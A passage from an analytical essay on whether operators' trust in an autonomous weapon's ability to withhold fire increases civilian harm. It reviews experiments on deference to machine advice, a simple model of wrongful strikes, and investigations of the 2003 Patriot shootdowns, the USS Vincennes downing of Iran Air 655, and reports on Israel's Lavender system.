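A study by Kahn and colleagues bears more directly on how an operator forms a belief about *c*. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and then gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, but in only 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference.

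So what cadets hear about testing can change how readily they act on advice. An operator told in a briefing that a weapon has passed extensive tests of its restraint might respond similarly, though the advice the cadets received was about an aircraft's identity. The cadets also had fixed time limits of 7 or 10 seconds, and the comparison covers how often they changed their minds, not how fast they decided.

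A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh may be a better analogy for restraint. They found that people monitoring highly reliable automation caught few of its failures. An operator who trusts a weapon's restraint is in a similar position, because they expect the weapon to intervene if something is wrong and may be reassured when it doesn't. But unlike the people in the experiment, who were supposed to catch the automation's failures, the operator expects the weapon to catch the operator's own mistakes.

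### How sure soldiers want the machine to be

Another approach is to ask soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues gave questionnaires to soldiers, mostly American, at exercises and online. In one, 22 soldiers gave their thresholds for acting against a person, a four-legged robot or a vehicle at different stages of the process leading to an attack. In a pilot questionnaire, ten soldiers did the same for scenarios under "weapons tight" and "weapons free" orders.

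The soldiers wanted the AI to report at least 60 per cent confidence, and 70 to 80 per cent on average. If an AI's reported confidence is accurate, 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1 that the target is lawful. In the threshold model, a soldier who requires those odds before firing thinks a wrongful attack is three times as bad as a missed target. In the truck example, where a wrongful attack is ten times as bad, the soldier would require about 91 per cent.

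The averages cover several kinds of target and several stages, so they don't show that soldiers accept a one-in-four chance of hitting the wrong person. For deciding where to point a camera, 70 per cent may be enough. In free-text answers, respondents asked for at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some suggested 100 per cent for friendly forces and civilians. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution because so few soldiers answered.

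The published averages don't separate the two orders. Comparing them could have been a useful check on the model, since soldiers should want more confidence under weapons tight, the stricter order, but ten people would be too few for a reliable test. As Mezzacappa and colleagues describe them, the questionnaires also don't compare a weapon that can refuse to fire with one that can't.

In some answers, soldiers said they would need to stay close to an AI system and watch it more carefully to make sure it was working, which suggests they would not check it less. It is unclear whether they would still do so after fifty uneventful missions. In *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, a presentation on the same research, Mezzacappa (2025) reports that soldiers wanted to control the weapon's lethality but did not want that control to be a burden. A weapon that restrains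 itself would be tempting because it would lighten that burden.

The Army's measure of trust in armed machines, also described in the presentation, has two factors: whether the device works and follows the mission plan, and whether it is negligent or dangerous. Neither factor separately measures whether people expect a weapon to refuse an unlawful attack after a person has approved it. One piece of advice to the designers was "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me", which is a request for restraint to protect the speaker rather than civilians.

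### Testing trust in refusal

| | Faster information | Less checking | Lower threshold | Trust in refusal to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salatino and colleagues | Yes, from response times | No, because the advice was never the worse choice | Partly, as willingness to risk allies | Not measured |
| Rovira and colleagues | Yes, from decision times | Yes, from decisions made when the software was wrong | No | Not measured |
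| Kahn and colleagues | No | Yes, when cadets accepted wrong advice they could have checked | No | Not measured |
| Mezzacappa and colleagues | No | Only from what soldiers said they would do | Partly, from the confidence soldiers said they wanted | Not measured |

A simple experiment could test directly whether trust in a weapon's restraint makes operators engage sooner. Experimenters would show operators the same ambiguous pictures of trucks, but tell one group that the weapon will strike whatever they approve, a second that it blocks half of wrongful attacks, and a third that it blocks 90 per cent. They would then record how long each operator looks, which attacks they approve and how likely they think each truck is to be a launcher.

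If the threshold model is right, the third group will approve attacks that the first group rejects, even when both groups think a truck equally likely to be a launcher. If the third group instead rates the same trucks as more likely to be launchers, it is mistakenly treating the weapon's safeguard as evidence about the target. The experimenters would have to wait until the end to reveal which attacks the weapon had blocked, because operators who saw the results during the experiment would adjust their trust.

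## Does that trust raise or lower the harm to civilians?

Operators who trust the weapon may approve attacks sooner and on weaker evidence, but the weapon also blocks some of their mistakes. Harm to civilians rises only if trust causes more mistakes than the weapon blocks. Researchers have not yet measured which effect is larger for a weapon that can withhold fire. In experiments on how much people defer to a machine's advice about who is an enemy, participants deferred anywhere from most of the time to hardly at all.

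### Counting wrongful strikes

Call a strike wrongful if it hits a person or object that the operator should have spared. The expected number of wrongful strikes is then:

wrongful strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

As in the threshold model, N is the number of attacks that operators authorise, e is the share of those attacks that would be wrongful, and c is the share of wrongful attacks that the weapon blocks. The figures below are invented to show how N, e and c interact.

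| | N | e | c | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon without restraint | 100 | 5% | 0% | 5 |
| Weapon with restraint, operators behave as before | 100 | 5% | 80% | 1 |
| Weapon with restraint, operators trust it | 300 | 10% | 80% | 6 |

In the last row, operators authorise 30 wrongful attacks and the weapon blocks 24. It carries out the other six, which is more than the unrestrained weapon did. But a commander who looked only at rates would see an improvement, because wrongful strikes have fallen from 5 per cent of authorised attacks to 2 per cent.

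Operators authorise N × e wrongful attacks. If that number grows by a factor of more than 1 ÷ (1 − c), civilians are worse off than they would be with no restraint at all. The limit is a doubling for a weapon that blocks half of wrongful attacks, and a fivefold increase for one that blocks 80 per cent. In the table, the number grew sixfold, from 5 to 30, because attacks tripled and the error rate doubled. Neither change alone would have made civilians worse off.

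Harm to civilians can rise even when operators don't overtrust the weapon. In the threshold model, an operator who correctly believes that the weapon blocks 90 per cent of wrongful attacks may approve an attack on 1 to 1 evidence where they used to need 10 to 1. Suppose the pictures are so poor that 11 of every 1,000 farm trucks pass the stricter threshold and 227 pass the looser one. A standard signal detection model gives these figures when launchers and farm trucks look much alike. The weapon blocks nine-tenths of the 227 attacks, leaving about 23 strikes on farm trucks instead of 11. In the same model, the operator now hits 773 of every 1,000 launchers instead of 216, provided the weapon blocks no lawful attacks. If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a missed launcher, total harm roughly halves, but the danger to farmers doubles. With clearer pictures, the danger to farmers would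 have fallen too.

The value of c also depends on who uses the weapon. It falls when the operator and the weapon make the same mistakes, which is likely if both rely on the same camera or intelligence report.

Suppose testers order attacks on 80 marked ambulances and 20 farm trucks loaded with pipe. The weapon blocks 95 per cent of the attacks on ambulances and 20 per cent of those on trucks, or 80 attacks in all, so the testers report a c of 80 per cent. But a careful operator hardly ever approves an attack on an ambulance. If this operator wrongly approves attacks on one ambulance and four trucks, the weapon will block 1.75 of the five on average, so the real c is 35 per cent. About three wrongful strikes get through, instead of the one expected from the test.

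Now suppose that trust makes operators careless, and they wrongly approve attacks on 20 ambulances and 10 trucks. The weapon blocks 21 of these 30 attacks, so c rises to 70 per cent. Its record looks twice as good as before, but it has made nine wrongful strikes instead of three. A high blocking rate in service may therefore mean that operators have become careless.

### Lawful attacks kill civilians too

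The formula leaves out civilians who die in lawful, proportionate attacks. If one civilian dies for every ten lawful attacks, the 95 lawful attacks in the table's first row kill nine or ten civilians and the 270 in the last row kill 27. Even a weapon that perfectly follows its rules would not block these attacks. So if trust mainly leads operators to attack more often, most of the added harm could be lawful.

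Software that finds targets can increase N whether or not anyone trusts a weapon to follow targeting rules. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) points out that the law allows but does not require armed forces to attack military targets, and that forces have often left lawful targets alone because they could not attack them all. He imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day.

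Fifty a day is about 18,000 a year. If a force attacked all of them and e stayed the same, a weapon would have to block more than 99 per cent of wrongful attacks to keep the number of wrongful strikes from rising. Shereshevsky presents this danger as theory and has not measured it. He also leaves open whether a state without such software would hold back in a bitter urban war or attack as much as its people could manage.

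### People who followed a random robot

The experiments concern advice, which in the formula changes e. Restraint acts through c, which none of them tested.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that bad advice could easily change people's decisions. Participants flew twelve simulated drone missions. In each, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds apiece, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, the participant chose again, and finally they fired a missile or withdrew.

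The robot disagreed in half the missions, regardless of who was right. Participants did not know this, and never found out whether their answers were correct. The briefing included pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. It also warned that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
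| Participants | 135 students | 423 adults online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Acted against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure can be worse than tossing a coin even though the robot's advice was random. If a person is right 65 per cent of the time and a robot contradicts them at random, about 65 per cent of its contradictions will be wrong. Someone who always gave in would be right in only 35 per cent of those cases. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so the loss of accuracy over all twelve missions should be roughly half what the table suggests.

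The robot's appearance had little effect on whether people followed it. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than its projection on a screen. In the second, people still changed their identifications in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain device that displayed its answers in a text box. People's opinion of the robot's ability mattered more. Those who considered it intelligent followed it more often, and participants in the second experiment rated its skill at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

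Participants were less likely to change a verdict of "civilian" than a verdict of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to spare them. If so, bad advice increases wrongful attacks by less than the fall in accuracy implies, because that fall also includes enemies whom participants wrongly spared.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble how militaries identify threats. They designed it to make people unsure and to make the decision feel serious. It was not especially stressful, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police officers.

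### Cadets who ignored the labels

Australian officer cadets were much harder to influence. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 81 of them play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team 500 metres away. Each cadet watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past the team. In one series the stranger produced a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. The cadets were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

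Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software puts on objects, and some of these labels were wrong. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels made no difference to their decisions, the researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. The labels still made no statistically significant difference. For strangers who really were armed, the researchers' model gives these chances of a correct decision to shoot:

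| | Incorrect label | Correct label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle, clear footage | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Rifle, blurred footage | 87.3% | 90.0% | 69.6% |
| Gun, clear footage | 91.9% | 96.5% | 89.4% |
| Gun, blurred footage | 95.9% | 93.2% | 97.7% |

Most of these differences are small. In the second row, the estimate without labels is about 20 points below the estimate with correct ones, but a sample of 27 cadets is too small to distinguish that gap from chance. If the gap is real, even incorrect labels helped, perhaps by drawing attention to the object.

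The camera clips are more worrying. The camera had an unusual shape, and the model estimates that most cadets would shoot a stranger who held it while wearing military clothing. The estimated chance that a cadet correctly held fire was 32 per cent in clear footage and 20 per cent in blurred footage. An accurate label might have prevented this mistake, but the researchers found no sign that it did. Their model estimates a single effect of labels for rifles and cameras together, though, so it could have missed a benefit confined to cameras.

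The cadets' accounts are less clear-cut than their decisions. When the footage was blurred, cadets said the labels helped them in 38 per cent of answers about correct labels and hindered them in 45 per cent of answers about incorrect ones. Many also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first error.

### Why the results may differ

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a journal article about the same cadets, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the briefing made the cadets sceptical by warning that labels could be wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's participants heard a similar warning from the robot itself and still followed the robot.

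Dobos and colleagues also think that people prefer what they can see for themselves to information from a machine. This explanation fits both results better. The Australian cadets had the stranger in front of them for many seconds, and they mostly felt sure they had decided correctly, even when they had just shot the wrong person. Holbrook's participants were trying to remember a symbol that had vanished, and their initial confidence averaged about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, initial confidence averaged 66 among those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed and 49 among those who changed it.

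The cadets could also catch the software's mistakes because they could see the stranger. If it labeled an obvious phone "rifle", they had a reason to doubt it. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, could complete all twelve missions without learning that the robot was useless.

Training may also matter. The cadets had practised shoot-or-hold decisions, whereas Holbrook's participants were students and members of the public. Kahn and colleagues' aircraft identification study allows a more direct comparison, because civilians and West Point cadets did the same task. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 civilians of similar age and education. But the civilians came from nine countries and took part three years earlier, so something other than training could explain part of the gap.

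Like the Australian cadets, an operator who relies on a weapon's restraint has training and may have seen the machine fail. But the operator is trusting the weapon to detect something they have missed, such as a child who runs into the road after launch. Like Holbrook's participants, they can't check that with their own eyes.

### The cost of too little trust

Distrust can also lead to civilian deaths. If a commander doubts a weapon that would block 80 per cent of wrongful attacks and sends an ordinary missile instead, there are four more wrongful strikes for every 100 attacks, as the first two rows of the earlier table show. Overriding the weapon has a similar effect. If operators release half of the attacks that the weapon was right to block, c falls from 80 to 40 per cent and wrongful strikes rise from one to three per 100 attacks.

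Operators might have understandable reasons to override the weapon's refusals. Suppose they authorise 100 attacks, five of them wrongful. The weapon blocks four of the five, but also blocks 10 per cent of the 95 lawful attacks, which is nine or ten. About 70 per cent of its refusals are then mistakes. A crew that keeps watching launchers escape could easily, and correctly, conclude that the weapon is usually wrong when it refuses. They should still obey it. If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a missed launcher, the four correct refusals prevent 40 units of harm and the mistaken ones cause fewer than ten. But people who lose faith in a label after one error may not make that calculation.

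*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the security expert Bruce Schneier highlighted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested a replica of a real targeting decision-support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong "algorithmic aversion", or reluctance to rely on the software, especially when collateral damage would be high. Shereshevsky, describing what appears to be the same research, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, but that this gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. He found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study.

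This distrust can help or harm civilians, depending on what the machine recommends. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve strikes, so their distrust of the software led to fewer approvals, which would have saved lives where the software was wrong. The same distrust of a weapon that refuses to fire would lead to more deaths. More detailed explanations could harm civilians by making operators more willing to approve bad targets, or protect civilians by persuading operators to accept a justified refusal.

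In the aircraft study, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures may overstate how much people distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their own answer. The study also counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the 516 trials counted for the cadets are about as many as all the easier trials in which they received AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch.

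### Can machine help prevent wrongful attacks?

The harm from deferring to a machine depends on how accurate the machine is. Holbrook's robot answered at random, so deferring to it made people's decisions worse. Deferring to a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to those of its human partner, would have improved them. If people who were right 72 per cent of the time had given in to 60 per cent of that robot's disagreements, their accuracy would have risen to about 83 per cent. Even with the random robot, participants were more likely to change their answer when they had been wrong, so its accidental corrections did some good.

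Software companies are trying to provide that sort of help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of Targeting Workbench, a Palantir application that the U.S. Air Force uses. Its AI tools can search documents and other unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target, which planners rarely have time to do by hand. If they found a report of a family sheltering in a barn, a planner could call off an attack that the no-strike list would have allowed.

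A demonstration can show that software finds such a report, but not how many wrongful attacks it prevents in use. Planners who expect the software to find the family may search less carefully themselves, which would put the families it misses in more danger than before. To learn which effect is larger, a military would have to compare the attacks its staff authorise with and without the software, and investigate enough of them to know which were wrongful. For a weapon with restraint, the military would also have to investigate the attacks the weapon blocked. The weapon's log could record that it blocked a strike on a truck, but someone would still have to find out whether the truck was carrying rockets or pipe.

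## What does the record of fielded systems show?

Militaries seldom investigate an attack that seemed to go well, but after a few disasters investigators have reconstructed what the machine displayed, what the crew believed and how long the crew had to decide. The fullest public accounts come from air defence. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they might have spared if they had trusted their machine more. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews trusted their machine too much, and their missiles shot down two allied aircraft.

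### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object and its computer classifies it. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, so in that mode it is a supervised autonomous weapon.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or returning jets that a computer could mistake for targets. The Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace, and early studies suggested that its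 software was too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases there. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic to meet Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very pleased with the Patriot after the war, and then cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley argued for caution in a 1992 paper, without success.

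The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the loss of a Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003. A Patriot battery shot the aircraft down as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at them. They sent an identification friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

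The crucial mistake was the computer's classification of a descending jet as an anti-radiation missile. The jet fit the computer's criteria, which covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the threat from Iraq.

The crew could check very little. Their encrypted query worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which might have given the crew another chance to recognise the jet, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. (The Ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, but it means that the battery was working alone,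 not that the weapon was.)

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the missile had been real, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

The board named eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the faulty transponder and the route the aircraft had to fly. It accepted that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. U.S. Central Command agreed, and its investigation blamed the transponder and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

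After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently so that someone would check again before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare them. But the batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's own seeker found a U.S. Navy F-18. The interceptor destroyed the jet and killed the pilot.

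Of these cases, this one comes closest to misplaced trust in a weapon's restraint. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed the machine's identification, whereas the tactical director expected the weapon not to fire without another order. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He may not have trusted the weapon's judgement at all, but he was wrong about what would make it fire. An operator could make the same mistake about a restraint that works exactly as designed.

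Someone could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board decided there had been enough evidence to do so, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight, and that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the Patriot crews had reason to trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

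Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, so nearly every crew could have watched the system spare friendly aircraft for the whole war without seeing it fail. But Patriots made only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, a rate the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. As in the earlier example of a sensor scanning a crowd, the two rates differ so much because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

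Crews had good reason to expect the Patriot to hit what it fired at, because it had succeeded against missiles. That success was almost no evidence that it would recognise a friendly jet whose transponder had failed. Crews who trusted it with jets because of its record against missiles were overtrusting it, even though much of their trust was deserved.

The Defense Science Board blamed three shortfalls. Identification friend-or-foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units could not share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control.

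More control helps only if operators can use it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing that found Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had deteriorated. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the crew's formal powers. He also doubts that training can entirely solve the problem, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never needs intervention. The Army later taught trainees to question the Patriot's classifications, but he says similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not go as planned.

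*Machine Failing* (2024) treats the Patriot shootdowns as failures in how the military acquired and developed its software. This usefully corrects accounts that consider only the crew, and the Tornado inquiry supports it, since programmers had chosen the criteria long before the crew in Kuwait had a minute to decide. But trust is still part of the explanation, because the bad criteria produced a false alarm and the crew's training made them likely to act on it.

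After a Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force stopped Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made friendly pilots safer, but it would not have protected people living under a missile's path, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. The Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq sent no more for them to stop. Hawley criticises the automatic mode but still thinks it has a place against large missile attacks, where operators who trust the machine too little could be overwhelmed.

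### The USS Vincennes

Discussions of automation bias often mention the Vincennes because it carried Aegis, then a very advanced combat system. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) makes it possible to test whether automation bias explains the shootdown, because investigators recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them, often second by second, with what the crew said they had seen.

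On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew of the Vincennes mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and warned it repeatedly by radio, but got no answer. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the plane, Captain Rogers fired two missiles. All of the roughly 290 people on board died.

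Aegis tracked the plane and displayed its altitude, speed and identification codes, but it could not identify types of aircraft. The crew decided what the plane was, and the captain, not Aegis, decided to fire and turned the firing key. The information the captain heard was badly wrong on two points and at best misleading on the others.

| | In the Aegis data | In the crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
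| Altitude in the last minute | Climbing from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet | Descending |
| Speed in the last minute | Roughly steady, at about 380 knots | Increasing |
| Identification code | Only one that civilian aircraft use | Also one that Iranian F-14s used |
| Course | Within the civilian air corridor, about 3 miles off its centre | Moving into an attack position |

The reports of a descent came mainly from one petty officer, whose console would have shown the plane climbing. Investigators thought he might have read out the decreasing distance to the plane as its altitude. Navy medical officers they consulted proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit it.

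The identification as an F-14 had a more mechanical cause. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an operator selected it on a device that displayed identification signals from a particular place. The device did not follow the plane and stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the F-14 code, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal to the ship. An officer then had a sailor check the published flight schedule. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the sailor missed Flight 655 partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late.

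Another crew member then labelled the plane "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain. After that, anyone who checked the display to see what Aegis had detected saw the crew's own guess about what the plane was.

The automation-bias interpretation is only partly right. The crew accepted a misleading signal from a machine, and nobody resolved the conflict with the main system, which never recorded the signal's code for the airliner. But the crew believed each other over the computer about the altitude.

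Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the plane and deciding to fire. He had intended to shoot at 20 miles but waited because the ship had not detected radar signals that would mark the plane as a fighter. The large screens he was watching could not show the plane's changing altitude. A console at his position could show it, but he usually left consoles to operators with better training. His air-warfare officer also had the correct altitude displayed in front of him but did not look at it. The officer explained that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him.

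The investigators found no negligence. They emphasised stress, lack of time and the gunboat battle, and said that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly so close to the fighting. They called the performance of Aegis excellent and thought the captain might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. That praise was a little generous, because the data were correct but hard to see, and the investigators also asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the identification device follow a selected aircraft.

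Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal, and censured the air-warfare officer for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was coming towards him from a military airfield and not responding to his warnings. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's recommendation.

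More reliance on the computer would probably have saved the airliner if Crist was right, but it might have changed nothing if Crowe was right. Neither view supports using the Vincennes as an example of a crew that obeyed its computer.

The US Department of Defense also does not describe anyone on board expecting Aegis to hold fire on their behalf. A weapon with suitable targeting rules might have held fire. A rule against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code in a civilian air corridor would have blocked both missiles, and Aegis had all the data needed to apply it. But Crowe pointed out that an attacker might use a civilian code and an air corridor as camouflage, and that a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. A captain whose weapon followed this rule would be less likely to kill 290 passengers, but more exposed to an enemy who had learned the rule.

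### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, recommends people as possible targets, so it has no restraint for anyone to trust. Most public information about it comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 and based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, since the militant groups had no women in their armed wings. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he shared a militant's name.

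The officers also said that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. That figure reportedly came from a manual check of whether several hundred of the people it selected were affiliated with Hamas. But Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration, and a clerk who works for it is normally a civilian. More than 10 per cent of the people Lavender selected may therefore have been unlawful targets.

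The figure also doesn't count people near the target. The officers said the military allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. If so, Lavender could have led to many civilian deaths even if it had never misidentified anyone, under a limit that people had chosen.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reported review times. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because the officers who say they saw the system in use are unnamed and the military has an obvious interest in the answer.

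Even if the reported review times are accurate, they would be evidence of reliance more than trust. An officer under pressure to produce targets might approve a name in 20 seconds while thinking the system works poorly. Holbrook's experiments with a robot that gave random advice show that people can readily defer to bad advice, but the participants were not under pressure to produce more targets.

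### Drones that choose at the end

Some drones in Ukraine guide themselves during the final approach, because jamming can cut the pilot's radio link at that stage. In the simplest arrangement, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen and the software steers towards it, so a person still chooses the target. But if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle after the link has failed, the pilot can't call off the attack, and software that only follows a shape has no rule that would make it stop.

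The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia seems to be a different case, since the drone's software reportedly chose what to hit after people had sent it there. Even so, the software would not have chosen to attack a petrol station, so describing the three deaths simply as the result of an AI-selected target would be a mistake.

To determine whether trust played a part, investigators would have to find out what the operators expected the software to do. The operators might have expected it to choose a military vehicle and hold fire if it found none, or they might have wanted it to hit anything that would burn. The flight path and explosion are consistent with both possibilities.

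### What cases can't show

The record does not include attacks that restraint prevented. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. In some of those cases, a transponder's reply may have stopped a crew who were about to fire. Nobody knows how often this happened, so the two recorded failures are not enough to calculate *c*, the share of wrongful attacks that the system blocked. The same problem would affect a newer weapon. If its operators had become careless and it caught nearly all their mistakes, there would be very few wrongful attacks to investigate.

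Secrecy makes it especially hard to tell what role people played. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report. The public version of the Vincennes investigation concludes that the captain acted within his rules of engagement but omits most of those rules, so readers cannot check the conclusion. Less information is often available about current wars, and a news article notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Armies also have reasons to mislead, since they may want to make their weapons seem more advanced than they are or to blame a machine for an officer's decision.

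Even a complete and honest inquiry into an accident would lack a comparison group. The Ministry of Defence blamed the loss of the Tornado partly on training that taught the Patriot crew to trust their system, but said that Patriot crews in general receive this training. Dozens of other batteries served in the same war without shooting down a friendly aircraft. Trust may well have made the accident more likely, but it can't by itself explain why this crew shot down a friendly aircraft and those crews did not.

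Comparing the periods before and after a change is not much better. A Patriot shot down the F-18 under a procedure that commanders had introduced after the loss of the Tornado, but they might have lost more aircraft without that procedure. The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft after the Air Force restricted them, but there were also no more enemy missiles for them to engage.

The nearest thing to a comparison is the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged that the plane was not a threat, and two of his crew remembered concluding that it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They were right that it was civilian. But the plane was not flying towards the Sides, and the Sides was not in the gunboat battle, so wrongly dismissing a threat would have endangered the Sides less than Rogers believed it would endanger the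 Vincennes.

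## Do operators feel less responsible, and do others blame them less?

The official inquiries into the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns asked who was at fault, which is a separate question from how responsible the crews felt or whom the public would have blamed. In experiments, people mostly say they feel somewhat less responsible when a machine helps them decide. Observers tend to blame an operator less as the machine does more of the work, though they may blame the commander more. None of these experiments involved a weapon that could refuse to fire.

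Experiments can measure how responsible an operator feels and how much others blame them, but not whether the operator deserves that blame.

### Two ways to measure the feeling

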